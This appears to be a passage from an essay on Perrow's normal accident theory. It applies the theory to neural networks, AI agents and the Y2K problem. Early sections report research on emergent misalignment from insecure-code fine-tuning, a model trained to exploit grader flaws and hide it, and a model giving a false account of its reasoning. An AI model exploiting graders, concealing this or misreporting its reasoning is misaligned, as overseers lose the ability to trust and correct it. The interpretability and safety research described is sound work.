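This may be the kind of interaction Perrow meant, since nobody had intended or expected it and checking the model's code would not have revealed it. But engineers may be able to prevent it. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training and found that the models learned to write insecure code first and became misaligned later. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90 percent of the new skill.

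Engineers may also be able to predict emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured the distance between a model's internal activity on each test question and its activity on the training examples, before any retraining. Questions closer to the training examples tended to get more harmful answers after retraining, with an average correlation between distance and harm of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They averaged the questions in groups of up to 20 and chose the layer that gave the best result, so the relationship for single questions is probably weaker. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also predicted where misalignment would appear from activity recorded before training.

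An interaction that engineers can forecast is much less dangerous than one they cannot, and Perrow would presumably have moved it towards the linear end of his scale. But these forecasts came after the discovery, and they predict only where a known kind of harm will appear. A developer would have to know about that kind of harm before measuring it, and the next surprising interaction might involve a different kind.

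Researchers also disagree about the cause of emergent misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) supports the persona explanation. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent in normal models, and the web documents most closely associated with those features included many stories about villains. Li and colleagues reject the idea that the model simply adopts an evil persona. In one test, they took the direction associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice. This made the second model more misaligned, much as the new operating instructions issued after Three Mile Island backfired.

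### Indirect information

Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, who lacked a reading they needed, researchers studying a neural network can read every number in it exactly. But they do not know what most of the numbers mean. Anthropic's circuit tracing, published in March 2025, is an ambitious attempt to find out.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) train a substitute for the model's perceptrons. The substitute is made of features, many of which have a recognizable meaning, and only a few are active at a time. For a given prompt, they add correction terms, called error nodes, wherever the substitute differs from the original. They then calculate how much each active feature contributed to each later one and draw the result as a graph. After discarding the weakest connections, they suppress or strengthen some features in the original model to check whether its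 output changes as the graph predicts.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer became "Sacramento". A second pathway led directly from Dallas to Austin, bypassing the Texas features. Almost every prompt they examined involved several such pathways, some reinforcing each other and some counteracting each other. In one case, where a user had tricked the model into giving a forbidden answer, some features pushed the model toward complying and others toward refusing.

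Circuit tracing can sometimes reveal information that a model withholds from its answers. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in an automated grader and not to disclose that it did so. A feature connected with those flaws was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the subject. When they gave the model the same questions without the conversation format, the feature was active for only one of them.

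However, the method has large gaps. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. In tests on a smaller model, the substitute without corrections chose the same next token as the original only half the time. Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections. Nobody can interpret the error nodes. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it shows what information moved between tokens but not why.

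Other groups have since reproduced many of the findings on small models. In a joint review introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, researchers from five organizations report that error nodes often prevent them from following the important connections. They also say that each graph records a single run. It can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general.

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended the method to models that interpret pictures, though it still relies on human experts to work out the final circuit. *DifFRACT* (2026) extended it to an image generator. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) describes a circuit with 347 nodes and 8,923 connections in a model with 70 billion parameters, and concedes that a circuit this size may be more than a person can understand.

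Unlike reactor operators, researchers can rerun the same prompt as many times as they like with a single feature changed. Nobody can repeat the first hour of Three Mile Island with the relief valve closed. Such experiments should eventually make it possible to explain many errors, but they don't much help someone supervising a product that is misbehaving now, who usually sees only the model's output and whatever explanation the model gives. Lindsey and colleagues found a case in which that explanation was false, because the model had started from an answer it was expected to reach and produced an intermediate result to fit.

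### Limited understanding

Perrow's description of a poorly understood process fits neural networks better than it fits most of the plants he studied. Barez and colleagues, writing in November 2026, say that researchers have not rigorously proved the main hypotheses of their field. Most circuit-finding methods explain the choice of one token, and behavior that develops over a long answer remains hard to explain. Finding a mechanism also does not guarantee control over it. A change that corrects one model may fail in another, and when researchers disable one part of a network, other parts sometimes take over its function.

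Behavioral tests can show that a model is able to do something, but they are weaker evidence of safety, because a model that has never done it in a test might still do it elsewhere. Examining the model's internal mechanisms could in principle settle whether it can, and Barez and colleagues see the present obstacles to this as open problems rather than permanent barriers.

Limited understanding depends partly on the people studying a network, so it can change without any change in the network. Knowing more would remove some surprises but would not by itself separate the network's shared parts.

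### What counts as a component

Whether a neural network is interactively complex depends on what its parts are, and there are several candidates.

| Candidate | Advantage | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | Has a definite place in the network | Often serves unrelated purposes |
| Layer, or a part of one | Researchers can switch it off | Does many jobs, and other parts may compensate |
| Feature | Often has a recognizable meaning | Depends on the method used to find it |
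| Whole network | Has clear inputs and outputs, and users can replace it | Hides the connections between its tasks |

Features seem the most promising, but Lindsey and colleagues admit that their notion of a feature "remains fuzzy". The joint review gives addition as an example. Other research suggests that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using a kind of trigonometry, but circuit tracing breaks this structure up into separate features that look like entries in a table of sums. The two descriptions may predict the same answers yet divide the computation into different parts.

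Shared neurons, competing pathways and emergent misalignment all support the view that a neural network is itself an interactively complex system. The evidence is strongest for models that developers are still training, because retraining a model in one area may change its behavior in another. It is weaker for a finished model, whose weights no longer change. Features in such a model clearly interact, but most of these interactions produce its normal behavior, and researchers have traced only a small share of them.

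Another view treats the network as one opaque component, with complexity arising only in the system around it. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* mostly takes this view, describing AI as a component that makes the wider system harder to understand. This matches how companies use models, much as plant operators treat a pump as a single replaceable part, however difficult its physics. The comparison works well for a model that only sorts invoices, but badly for one that writes a company's code, answers its customers and checks both for mistakes. The company would list these as three separate functions, though one fault in the model could affect them all. Emergent misalignment shows that such faults can cross between tasks that seem unrelated.

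A third possibility is that Perrow's theory does not apply, because nothing inside a network fails. Unlike a valve, which can stick open, a neuron always performs its arithmetic correctly, even when the network's answer is terrible. This objection is partly mistaken, because parts can interact in unplanned ways without breaking. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* describes an old example from engineering, the "bursting" of controllers that adjust themselves to the machine they control. During a long calm period, such a controller receives too little information to keep its settings accurate, so they drift until the machine suddenly begins to oscillate. The oscillation supplies new information, and the controller recovers without any part having broken.

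The objection is stronger against the idea of a normal accident inside a network, because a normal accident requires several failures to combine. We can tell that a part has failed only if we know what it was supposed to do. A feature that emerged from training has no specification, unlike the relief valve at Three Mile Island. For now, people can identify failures only where someone has stated a requirement, such as answering correctly or refusing to help with a crime.

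These experiments are evidence that neural networks have a good deal of interactive complexity, enough that a company should not treat two uses of the same model as independent. But none of them shows several failures inside a network combining to cause an accident. Emergent misalignment had one cause, the bad training data, which the researchers introduced deliberately.

A better test would start from a harmful answer that a model gave in ordinary use. Researchers would look for two or more mechanisms that together produced the answer, then suppress each in turn. If suppressing any one of them prevented the harm, and each had seemed harmless in the developer's tests, that would be strong evidence that a network can have something like a system accident internally. If a model's error rates on separate tasks instead predicted how often it failed when the tasks were combined, a company could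 safely treat the model as a single component.

Neither result would establish that an internal part had failed. That would require separate teams using different methods to find the same parts and agree on their functions before an error occurred. Current methods do not yet meet this standard. One problem Barez and colleagues list with sparse autoencoders, a common tool for finding features, is that the features can vary with the random numbers used to start training.

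## Attempts to measure complexity and coupling

Perrow gave no units for complexity or coupling, so there is no agreed scale for judging whether a neural network is more complex than an oil refinery. Hopkins argues that these poorly defined concepts leave serious doubt about which accidents the theory covers, and that it covers very few in any case. Without a scale, an analyst can call almost any disaster a normal accident by finding two parts that affected each other and a moment when time ran out, much as Bianchi and colleagues did with Chernobyl.

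In *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* (2013), Silvast and Kelman give two reasons why the theory seems impossible to disprove. First, a plant that has never had a normal accident may still have one later. Second, whether an accident counts as normal depends on where the investigator draws the boundary of the system. For example, the failures inside the plant at Three Mile Island combined in a way its operators could not understand. But if the system includes the manufacturer, whose engineer had warned of the operators' error, the accident looks more like a known fault that nobody corrected. Silvast and Kelman would still teach the theory to people who design and run technology, because society does not act as if it were true, even if it is a truism.

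The first problem is less serious than it looks. One healthy smoker does not refute the claim that smoking causes cancer, but a comparison of many smokers with many non-smokers could have refuted it. Similarly, Perrow's theory implies that complex, tightly coupled systems have more system accidents than other systems, and a large enough comparison could show that they don't. Researchers would need a measure of complexity and coupling to rank the systems before counting the accidents.

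### Oil refineries

Refineries suit such a comparison because they are numerous and do similar work. *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) presents a statistical test of this kind and notes that very few people had tested the theory since 1984. Frederick Wolf, the researcher most associated with this approach, began it in a doctoral thesis in 2000.

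Wolf described a refinery as a set of processing units joined by pipes, with nodes where operators monitor and control parameters such as flow, pressure and temperature. His index of complexity multiplies together the number of states each parameter can be in:

C = Q₁ × Q₂ × … × Q_N

where Q₁ is the number of possible states of the first parameter and N is the number of parameters in the whole refinery. The result is the largest number of states the refinery could be in. If a small plant had 30 parameters, each of which could be low, normal or high, its index would be 3³⁰, or about 206 trillion. One more node with three such parameters would multiply that by 27. For coupling, Wolf used a much simpler classification. He treated continuous processes as tighter than batch processes, because their steps come in a fixed order and cannot wait.

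*Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* (Sammarco, 2005) summarizes a thesis which found that refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more accidental releases of hazardous material and more fires and explosions. After that thesis, *Normal accident theory validated* (Wolf, 2002) examined 70 US refineries from 1993 to 1997, using accidental releases to measure reliability. It found a relationship between releases and the resources available to a refinery, with a p-value of 0.01. If resources made no difference, chance alone would produce a relationship at least this strong in about one in a hundred samples. The p-value does not measure the size of the effect.

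These results fit Perrow's theory, but "validated" is too strong. The index measures a refinery's size more than its interactions. Thirty gauges give the same score whether they all affect one another or never do. Strong connections can even reduce the number of states a plant can reach, since a pressure and a temperature that always rise together have fewer combinations than if they varied freely. A larger refinery also has more valves that can leak, so unless the comparison controls for size, a higher index would correlate with more releases even if no two failures ever combined.

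The outcome measure is also broad. Releases include both a leak from one corroded pipe and a leak caused by an unforeseen combination of four failures. If system accidents are as small a share at refineries as Perrow estimated for nuclear plants, at least nine in ten of the releases Wolf counted were component failure accidents, which the theory is not meant to explain.

The finding about resources may be the most useful. Wolf suggests that tight coupling can result from managers' budget decisions as well as from the manufacturing process. A refinery with no spare staff or stock has less slack, whatever its chemistry. But a refinery that is short of money may also neglect maintenance and have more ordinary leaks, so both explanations predict a relationship between money and releases.

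### An office lighting system

John Sammarco, an engineer at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, wanted a measure that designers could apply to a computer-controlled machine before anyone built it, when changes are cheap. He was concerned with mining, where such machines had sometimes started or moved unexpectedly. He knew of only one earlier attempt to make the theory measurable, Wolf's index, which worked only for refineries.

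Sammarco used software to turn a system's requirements, which describe what it must do, into a graph. Each node is a variable, such as a sensor reading or the state of a light, and each arrow shows that one variable depends on another. He counted 13 features in Perrow's theory and chose three that such a graph could show: how interconnected the system is, how many common-mode connections it has, and how many things control each variable. He then proposed 15 metrics for these three features.

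One of these metrics is cyclomatic complexity, which software engineers have used since the 1970s. It counts the independent paths through a graph:

V = e − n + 2

where e is the number of arrows and n the number of nodes. Take four nodes, A to D. If A leads only to B, B only to C, and C only to D, there are three arrows, so V is 3 − 4 + 2 = 1. Now suppose that A leads to B, C and D, that B leads to C, D and back to itself, and that C leads to D. There are still four nodes but seven arrows, and V is 5. The five paths are A–D, A–B–D, A–C–D, A–B–C–D, and one that goes round the loop at B before continuing to D. Any other route is a combination of these. A second metric, out-degree, counts the arrows leaving a node and serves as a sign of common-mode connections. A has one such arrow in the first graph and three in the second, so a fault in A spreads directly to more of the system.

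To test whether the metrics reflected users' experience, Sammarco had 32 people run a computer simulation of an automatic office lighting system. Each person did three sets of tasks on a more complex version and a simpler one, half of them in one order and half in another. After each set, they rated the system from 1 to 5 on how predictable it was, how easy its state was to observe, and how usable it was. Observers who did not know the purpose of the research took notes, which counted for 30 percent of the scores. Sammarco discarded the answers of four people who gave almost everything top marks even though the observers saw them struggling.

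The remaining 28 people found the complex version much less predictable, giving it a median score of about 2.5 in each set of tasks, against 4.4 to 5 for the simpler version. The gaps for the other two qualities were smaller. Sammarco then looked for the weighted mix of metrics that best matched the ratings. Five of the 15 metrics correlated with this mix at more than 0.25, his threshold for a useful metric, and the ratings fell as these five rose. Cyclomatic complexity, measured around the most important variables, had the highest correlation at 0.54, and the other four were between 0.27 and 0.32.

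This is decent evidence that people find a system with more connections harder to predict, but the experiment could do little to distinguish between the metrics. There were three sets of tasks, each in two versions, so each metric could take at most six values, and the complex version was designed to score higher on complexity in general. Sammarco's statistical checks resampled the same people and the same six combinations. He acknowledges that he studied one system and a fairly uniform group, mostly engineers, and that the metrics alone cannot predict outcomes. He also used people's opinions as his outcome rather than accidents, and none of the three features he measured concerns coupling.

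AI agents are also hard to measure this way because they choose each step as they work. A program that always uses ten tools in the same order has nine arrows and a cyclomatic complexity of 1. If an agent may use any of the ten after any other, there are 90 arrows and the complexity is 82. The higher figure is a reasonable sign of how many sequences a tester would have to consider. But it depends only on the agent's permissions, so it would be the same for an agent that nearly always uses the tools in one sensible order and for one whose order varies widely.

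### Rating AI applications

Williams and Yampolskiy, in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, proposed a scheme in 2021 that relies on judgment instead of graphs. An assessor first lists the things an AI system controls, which they call its targets, and estimates the most damage that a malicious person in control of each target could do. The assessor then rates the coupling and the complexity around each target and reads off the risk of a system accident:

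| Coupling | Linear interactions | Moderate | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Medium | High | Catastrophic |
| Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Low | Low | Low | Medium |

A similar table combines the energy in the system with how poorly people understand the technology to estimate how much harm an accident would do and whether it would reach bystanders or future generations. Four more ratings concern the chance that a person will step in soon enough: the delay before the AI's output takes effect, how observable the system is, how much attention people pay to it, and how easily they can correct a failure. Each result leads to a recommendation. For instance, if the delay is short and people see little of what is happening, the owner should add some form of oversight.

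One of Williams and Yampolskiy's examples is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew after users manipulated it into producing hate speech. Tay's posts appeared within seconds. The researchers rated its observability 1 out of 5 and its coupling and complexity high, because social networks are densely connected and social interactions are subtle. The table therefore classifies the risk of a system accident as catastrophic. They recommended that a person check each post before publication, which would probably have worked.

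The rating is odd, though. The worst damage they foresaw from Tay was to Microsoft's reputation, and they rated the potential harm to other people as low in their second table. They also rated HAL 9000, the fictional computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and scored its control of the ship's life support as high, one step below Tay. The scheme records possible deaths in a separate column, so an attentive reader would not conclude that Tay was more dangerous. But "catastrophic" is a confusing name for a score that depends only on complexity and coupling.

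A second assessor might also produce different numbers. The scheme defines a system as easy to correct if people can switch it off without disrupting anything else. Williams and Yampolskiy note that switching Tay off had no practical downside, yet they gave it only 2 out of 5 for correctability. They admit that the difference between linear and complex interactions is subjective, since a process that confuses a beginner may be simple to an expert. They also concede that finer grades of coupling would probably be arbitrary. They estimate that a Roomba vacuum cleaner could do at most about $200 of damage, but they mention in a footnote a similar robot that became tangled in the hair of someone asleep on the floor, who needed paramedics to get free.

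The scheme is useful as a checklist because it makes a developer ask what the AI controls and who would notice a fault. It has little value as a test of Perrow's theory until several people have independently rated the same systems and someone has compared their ratings with later accidents.

### Measures for groups of agents

More recent proposals concentrate on groups of AI agents. The simplest counts possible connections. *Agentic Software* (2026) points out that among n components there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, each of which may or may not interact, so the number of possible patterns is

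2^(n(n − 1)/2)

For ten components this is about 35 trillion. *Agentic Software* presents the figure as an upper limit that real systems do not reach, and uses it to explain why large software projects become hard to understand. The measure has the same weakness as Wolf's index, since any two systems with ten components get the same score.

*The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for controlling AI agents in companies, includes the interactions themselves. It writes the risk of a group of agents as

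R = ΣRᵢ + Σφ(i, j) + higher-order terms

where Rᵢ is the risk from agent i on its own and φ(i, j) is the extra risk from the effect of one agent on another. Testing agents one at a time reveals only the first sum. This states the problem well, but filling in the other terms would take enormous effort. Twenty agents have 380 ordered pairs, 1,140 groups of three and 4,845 groups of four. An accident like Three Mile Island, with its four failures, would belong among the higher-order terms, where there are the most combinations to test and each is the least likely to occur in a test.

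*The CASE Framework* also recommends keeping k below a critical value. In models of this type, k is the average number of further errors that one error sets off. If k is 0.5, a single error leads on average to a total of 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 errors, including the first. At 0.9 the total is 10, and at 1 or above a cascade may grow until it runs out of agents. Recommended ways to keep k low include automatic cut-offs between agents and separate budgets for different groups. Dividing the agents into isolated cells also limits any cascade to the size of its cell.

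Unlike the interaction terms, k could be estimated from a company's ordinary records, by tracing how often one agent's mistake led to another's. It would rise before a disaster if small cascades were becoming longer. However, it covers only errors that spread. If twenty agents run on the same foundation model and all misread an instruction at once, no error has passed between them, and k could be close to zero. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* combines the two dangers under "Strong Coupling", in which agents are both too close and too similar. A measure would need to separate them, because cutting the connections between agents does not fix a fault they all share, and using several different models does little to slow an error passing from one agent to the next.

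### Coupling as a ratio of times

None of these measures captures the lack of time and slack in Perrow's idea of tight coupling. Williams and Yampolskiy define coupling by the number and strength of a component's connections, and their separate ratings for delay, attention and correctability come closer to it. Those ratings suggest a simple calculation:

coupling ratio = time operators need to notice and act ÷ time a fault needs to do harm

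People can stop the fault before it does harm if the value is below 1, but not if it is above 1. The following figures are invented to illustrate the calculation. In the first two rows, a bank uses an AI system to score loan applications, an employee reviews each score after two days, and the bank pays out after ten days. In the last two rows, an AI agent deletes records from a company's live database, and an engineer needs 15 minutes to see the alarm, understand it and stop the agent.

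| Case | Time to notice and act | Time to harm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One loan application scored wrongly | 50 hours | 10 days | 0.2 |
| A slight bias in all the scores, visible only in quarterly figures | 90 days | 10 days | 9 |
| Agent's deletions take effect at once | 15 minutes | 5 seconds | 180 |
| Agent's deletions take effect after half an hour | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 0.5 |

An engineer who reacted twice as fast would only reduce the agent's ratio from 180 to 90, while a half-hour delay would bring it below 1. The bank's ratio depends on the fault. Its reviewers can catch a single bad score, but a bias that isn't visible in any one application will affect hundreds of customers before it shows up in the figures. If reviewers approve scores without reading them, even a single error could go unnoticed indefinitely.

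The ratio gives sensible results for the reactor at Three Mile Island. The operators took eight minutes to find the closed emergency valves, and the steam generators could boil dry in two or three minutes, so the ratio was roughly 3 to 4. Other manufacturers' designs would have taken longer to boil dry, giving a ratio of 0.3 to 0.5. But the delay did little damage, so the result depends on which harm the analyst considers.

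The same accident shows that the ratio depends on complexity. Closing the backup valve to end the leak was easy, but nobody did it for two hours, and nearly all of that time was spent working out what was wrong. When a system's failures are hard to understand, operators need a long time to respond, and that time is hard to estimate in advance because it depends on which failures combine. A drill with a familiar fault will make the ratio look better than it is. Averages will too, because the dangerous cases are those where the slowest response coincides with the fastest fault.

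### What a usable measure would need

Anyone measuring an AI system has to fix its boundary first and keep it. Williams and Yampolskiy advise assessors to repeat the analysis with different boundaries between the AI and its surroundings, to find the most relevant one. This is good advice for a designer looking for hazards, but in a test of the theory it would let a researcher choose, after an accident, whichever boundary made the accident look normal. For the bank, the researcher would have to say beforehand whether the system includes the reviewers, the payment network and other banks that use the same model.

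Accidents alone will rarely provide enough data. Suppose that one group of products has a system accident once in 100 years of operation and a second group once in 200. A researcher would need about 2,400 years of operation from each group, such as 800 products over three years, for the expected difference in accident rates to be twice its standard error. If near misses were 20 times as common as accidents in both groups, 120 years from each would be enough.

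Counts of near misses can mislead because careful companies report more of them and may look worse for it. Maas also warned that people may not recognize near misses in AI systems at all. Automatic records, such as blocked actions and reversed changes, would help with the reporting problem but not much with recognition. Researchers also need records from systems where nothing went wrong. Perrow observed that when investigators find conditions A and B after an accident, they blame those conditions, but nobody examines the plants that had A and B and no accident.

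Finally, the predictions have to be made before the accidents happen. A researcher could publish complexity scores and coupling ratios for several hundred products, and investigators who had not seen them could later decide which accidents were system accidents. The results would count against the theory if high-scoring products had no more system accidents than the rest, or if the amount each product was used predicted these accidents just as well. Public forecasts in this field are rare, but one was made as the year 2000 approached, when many computers seemed likely to misread the date.

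## The Year 2000 computer problem as a test of the theory

The Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, arose because many computers stored only the last two digits of each year and so could not distinguish 2000 from 1900. Perrow discussed the danger in a postscript to the new edition of *Normal Accidents*, which appeared in paperback in November 1999.

### The fault

Programmers began storing years as two digits in the 1950s and 1960s, when computer memory was very expensive. They expected the problem to disappear as owners replaced their machines, according to the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. Many programs stayed in use longer than expected. A program that worked out the age of someone born in 1960 would calculate 99 − 60 = 39 in 1999, and 00 − 60 = −60 in 2000. It might then print nonsense, reject the record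 or stop.

The obvious fix was to find every two-digit year and add the missing digits. The New York Review of Books explained in 1999 that this was simple in principle but a huge and tedious job, because programs handled dates in so many obscure ways. The roughly 50 billion chips built into medical devices, factory controls and vehicles were also nearly impossible to check.

A cheaper repair, called windowing, kept two-digit years and chose a pivot year. With a pivot of 30, a program reads 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029, and 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999. But if another program uses a pivot of 50, the first program reads 40 as 1940 and the second reads it as 2040. Each program works correctly alone, and the error appears only when they exchange data, which is the kind of unplanned interaction Perrow described.

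Perrow compared old software to the refineries Frederick Wolf studied. The largest and most complex refineries in Wolf's sample were also the oldest, at about 70 years, and people had added to them for longer than anyone working there could remember. The US Air Force found its computers similarly complex. The National Research Council's *Technology Risk as a Socially Embedded Issue* (2007) reports that dependencies between units were the biggest obstacle to repairs, and that attempts to divide the problem into separate parts mostly failed.

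### What Perrow predicted

Perrow wrote that Y2K "could be the quintessential Normal Accident". He reasoned that nobody could anticipate every small failure to read a date or imagine how these failures would interact, and that tight coupling "can bring about a cascade of failures". He also criticized a report by the electricity industry's reliability body for its optimism. The industry called itself ready, but it meant that it could cope with problems, not that it would avoid them.

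This was a warning about what could happen, and it gave no probability. Princeton University Press's description of the book dropped the "could be" and called Y2K the quintessential normal accident of our time.

Perrow also explained in advance how he would interpret the result, according to MIT Technology Review's review of *Normal Accidents* (2000). Breakdowns and social chaos would support his view that critical systems were too computerized and too tightly linked. An uneventful January 1 would mean either that systems were less interdependent than people thought or, more likely, that the preparations had worked. He called Y2K "a kind of test of the robustness of societies", but his view would have been weakened only if January 1 was quiet because systems were less interdependent.

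### What happened

The Senate committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), found hundreds of computer problems, most of them quickly corrected and none seriously disruptive. About $50 million in American Medicare payments arrived a day late. A ground station for a US spy satellite system failed. Seven American nuclear plants had minor faults, all in systems unrelated to safety. The police of the Navajo Nation lost seven of their eight dispatch servers and dispatched officers manually until January 19.

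Some of the trouble came from the repairs. In Manatee County, Florida, changes meant to prevent date errors produced incorrect utility bills, and 20,000 customers got the corrected ones a month late. The emergency telephone system in Charlotte, North Carolina, broke down on December 29 during Y2K testing. These cases fit Perrow's argument about safety devices, though the failures did little harm.

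A series of transmission-line failures in Pakistan is the item on the committee's list that most resembles his cascade. The committee did not establish that a date problem caused these failures, and it says it could not verify each incident on the list or attribute it to Y2K.

The US Commerce Department estimated that American government and business had spent about $100 billion on repairs, while the research firm Gartner put the figure at $150 billion to $225 billion. Worldwide estimates ranged from $320 billion to $500 billion. The committee judged that the effort had been justified, because the evidence available in 1998 and early 1999 suggested that doing less was too risky. This reasoning supports the decision to spend the money, but it doesn't show how much damage the repairs prevented.

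The economist John Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, complains that governments never properly compared the costs and benefits. Australia's report on an estimated A$12 billion of public and private spending was 17 pages long. Quiggin had been a public skeptic since before 2000 and so had his own forecast to defend, but his complaint seems fair.

### Countries that did little

If the repairs prevented a disaster, countries that made fewer of them should have suffered more.

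| Country | Preparation | Problems reported |
|---|---|---|
| United States | About $100 billion | Late payments, wrong bills, a satellite ground station down |
| United Kingdom | Similar spending per person to the US, by some estimates | Computer failures at about 5 percent of private firms, birth certificates dated 1900 |
| Italy | Official body first met in February 1999, and repairs covered only critical systems | Court systems down in Naples and Venice, faults in 20 small town governments |
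| Russia | Lower spending per person than the US | Telephone faults, and 8,900 people without heat after a boiler pump failed |

Officials had predicted a much bigger difference. Taskforce 2000, a British body, advised travelers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the New Year. The American and Australian governments planned to withdraw most of their embassy staff from some unprepared countries. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows (2000) wrote that the claim that repairs had saved the world "lost all credibility" as midnight passed through Asia and Russia without disaster.

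Small American businesses provide a second comparison. Surveys had indicated that many of the more than 23 million were not ready, but few reported failures. The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion explained that firms tend not to report problems they can fix quickly. Quiggin takes this as an admission that most small businesses could wait for something to break and then repair it, a policy called "fix on failure".

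Underreporting is certainly a problem. The Senate committee found that 32 countries, including Britain, Canada and Germany, had reported no incidents to the international monitoring center, although reliable news services had reported many. According to the Deseret News article *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*, Senator Robert Bennett, the committee's chairman, said people abroad were embarrassed and kept quiet. But a government could not have hidden a national blackout or a collapse of the banks, so the comparison is much better evidence about disasters than about minor faults.

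### Four explanations

A simple formula helps to separate the main explanations for the quiet New Year:

disruption = N × (1 − r) × s

Here N is the number of systems with a harmful date fault, r is the share repaired in time, and s is the average disruption per remaining fault, including anything it sets off elsewhere. If repairs prevented a disaster, r was close to 1. If people exaggerated the danger, N was small. If systems were loosely coupled, s was small.

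Suppose one country repaired 95 percent of its faulty systems and another repaired 50 percent. With equal N and s, the second country would have ten times as many faults left and ten times the disruption. If the damage came from faults combining, the gap would be wider, because ten times as many faults make about a hundred times as many pairs. Perrow's theory therefore implies that poorly prepared countries should have had disproportionately more disruption. They did not, which suggests that N or s was small.

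There is good evidence that N was small for embedded chips. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3 percent of them to fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 reduced the estimate to 0.001 percent. For 50 billion chips, the expected number of failures fell from at least a billion to about 500,000.

Quiggin also argues that events in 1999 should have reassured people. Gartner had expected 35 percent of failures to occur that year, because many programs use future dates or work in financial years. Nobody reported the failure of a critical system, so Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was zero. This goes a little too far, because the lack of reported failures in 1999 was strong evidence against widespread failure but weak evidence against one or two serious ones. If ten critical failures had been coming, each with a 35 percent chance of occurring in 1999, the chance of seeing none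 that year would have been only about 1 percent. If two had been coming, it would have been 42 percent. Gartner also expected chip failures to peak at the rollover itself.

Managers had reasons to overstate the danger. Quiggin notes that a manager who recommended waiting would gain little by being right and might be blamed for any failure, whereas one who recommended repairs could credit the repairs if nothing happened. The manager of a large British project told Stuart Umpleby, a management scholar at George Washington University, that he expected small effects but did not tell his superiors, because he needed their support to get the work done.

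But N was not zero. Shops that had not installed a free update to their CyberCash payment software charged some customers twice, and a trucking firm in Portland that had skipped an update lost access to its accounts. Repairs clearly prevented many more errors like these. The errors that did occur show that s was often small, since a customer who is wrongly charged can wait a week for a refund. In terms of the coupling ratio, staff needed hours or days to correct most of these faults, and serious harm would have taken longer to develop.

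Some of this slack was temporary, so the world's computer systems were more loosely coupled that night than on an ordinary one. Companies had extra staff on duty at midnight, and operators in several countries switched to manual control. Nigeria disconnected telephone companies that were not ready. The Canberra Times reports in *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour* that the Australian Treasury had pointed out beforehand that firms could plan alternatives because they knew the precise timing.

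A fourth explanation is that Y2K could not have tested the theory. Perrow wrote that failures in a normal accident interact "in ways that could not be anticipated". But the journalist Robert Cringely, who wrote *Remembering Y2K* (2009), had described the Y2K fault in a 1991 book, and everyone knew the date on which it would take effect. It was also a common-mode failure, with the same mistake repeated in millions of places.

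Y2K was still a partial test. Perrow's claim concerned what would happen after the first failures, when foreseen errors combined in unforeseen ways. Y2K produced many small failures within a few days, and as far as anyone knows they did not combine into a disaster. That counts against his picture of a society so tightly connected that small computer errors would bring it down. It is little evidence either way on whether individual plants are prone to normal accidents.

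### What the comparison leaves open

American systems were more numerous and more closely connected than those in countries that made fewer repairs, so the same neglect might have done more damage in the United States. Quiggin answers that countries with older computers should have had the worst problems, since those machines were the most likely to store two-digit years. Both points could be true, because countries with older computers could have had a larger share of faulty systems even if American systems had more connections between them.

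The Senate committee lists several ways in which the less prepared countries caught up: they borrowed American tools and experience, multinational companies fixed their local operations, and a good deal of work took place in the last two months of 1999. Many organizations set their clocks back, which avoided the fault temporarily. Readiness figures were also unreliable. Umpleby describes how a manager might count a system as fixed once a vendor had signed the contract to repair it.

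The comparison is weakest for critical, tightly coupled systems, which Perrow's theory is mainly about, because hardly anyone left one entirely unrepaired. Even Italy worked on its critical systems, and Quiggin exempts a few that must run continuously from his advice to wait for failures. The comparison is good evidence that much of the spending on ordinary office computers was unnecessary, but it doesn't show what would have happened if an American power grid or payment network had been left unrepaired.

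### A warning that prevents its own test

When people act on a warning and no disaster follows, they may conclude that the warning was foolish. They may just as easily credit their precautions, even if there was never much danger. Quiggin writes in *Y2K* that hardly anyone has changed their mind about the Year 2000 problem in the twenty-five years since.

The theory could have been tested despite the repairs by predicting what would happen to systems that nobody repaired. For instance, Perrow could have predicted that at least one in a hundred organizations with unrepaired software would suffer a failure that spread to another organization within a week. An investigator could then have checked a sample of these organizations, even if everyone else had repaired theirs. Engineers could also have copied a group of linked systems, moved the clocks forward before making repairs, and recorded how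 many faults spread. Power companies did move their clocks forward, but mainly to find out whether their own plants would work.

The theory can be tested again in 2038, when the timers in some UNIX operating systems run out of room. The Senate committee expected few problems, partly because Y2K had made people alert to such dates.

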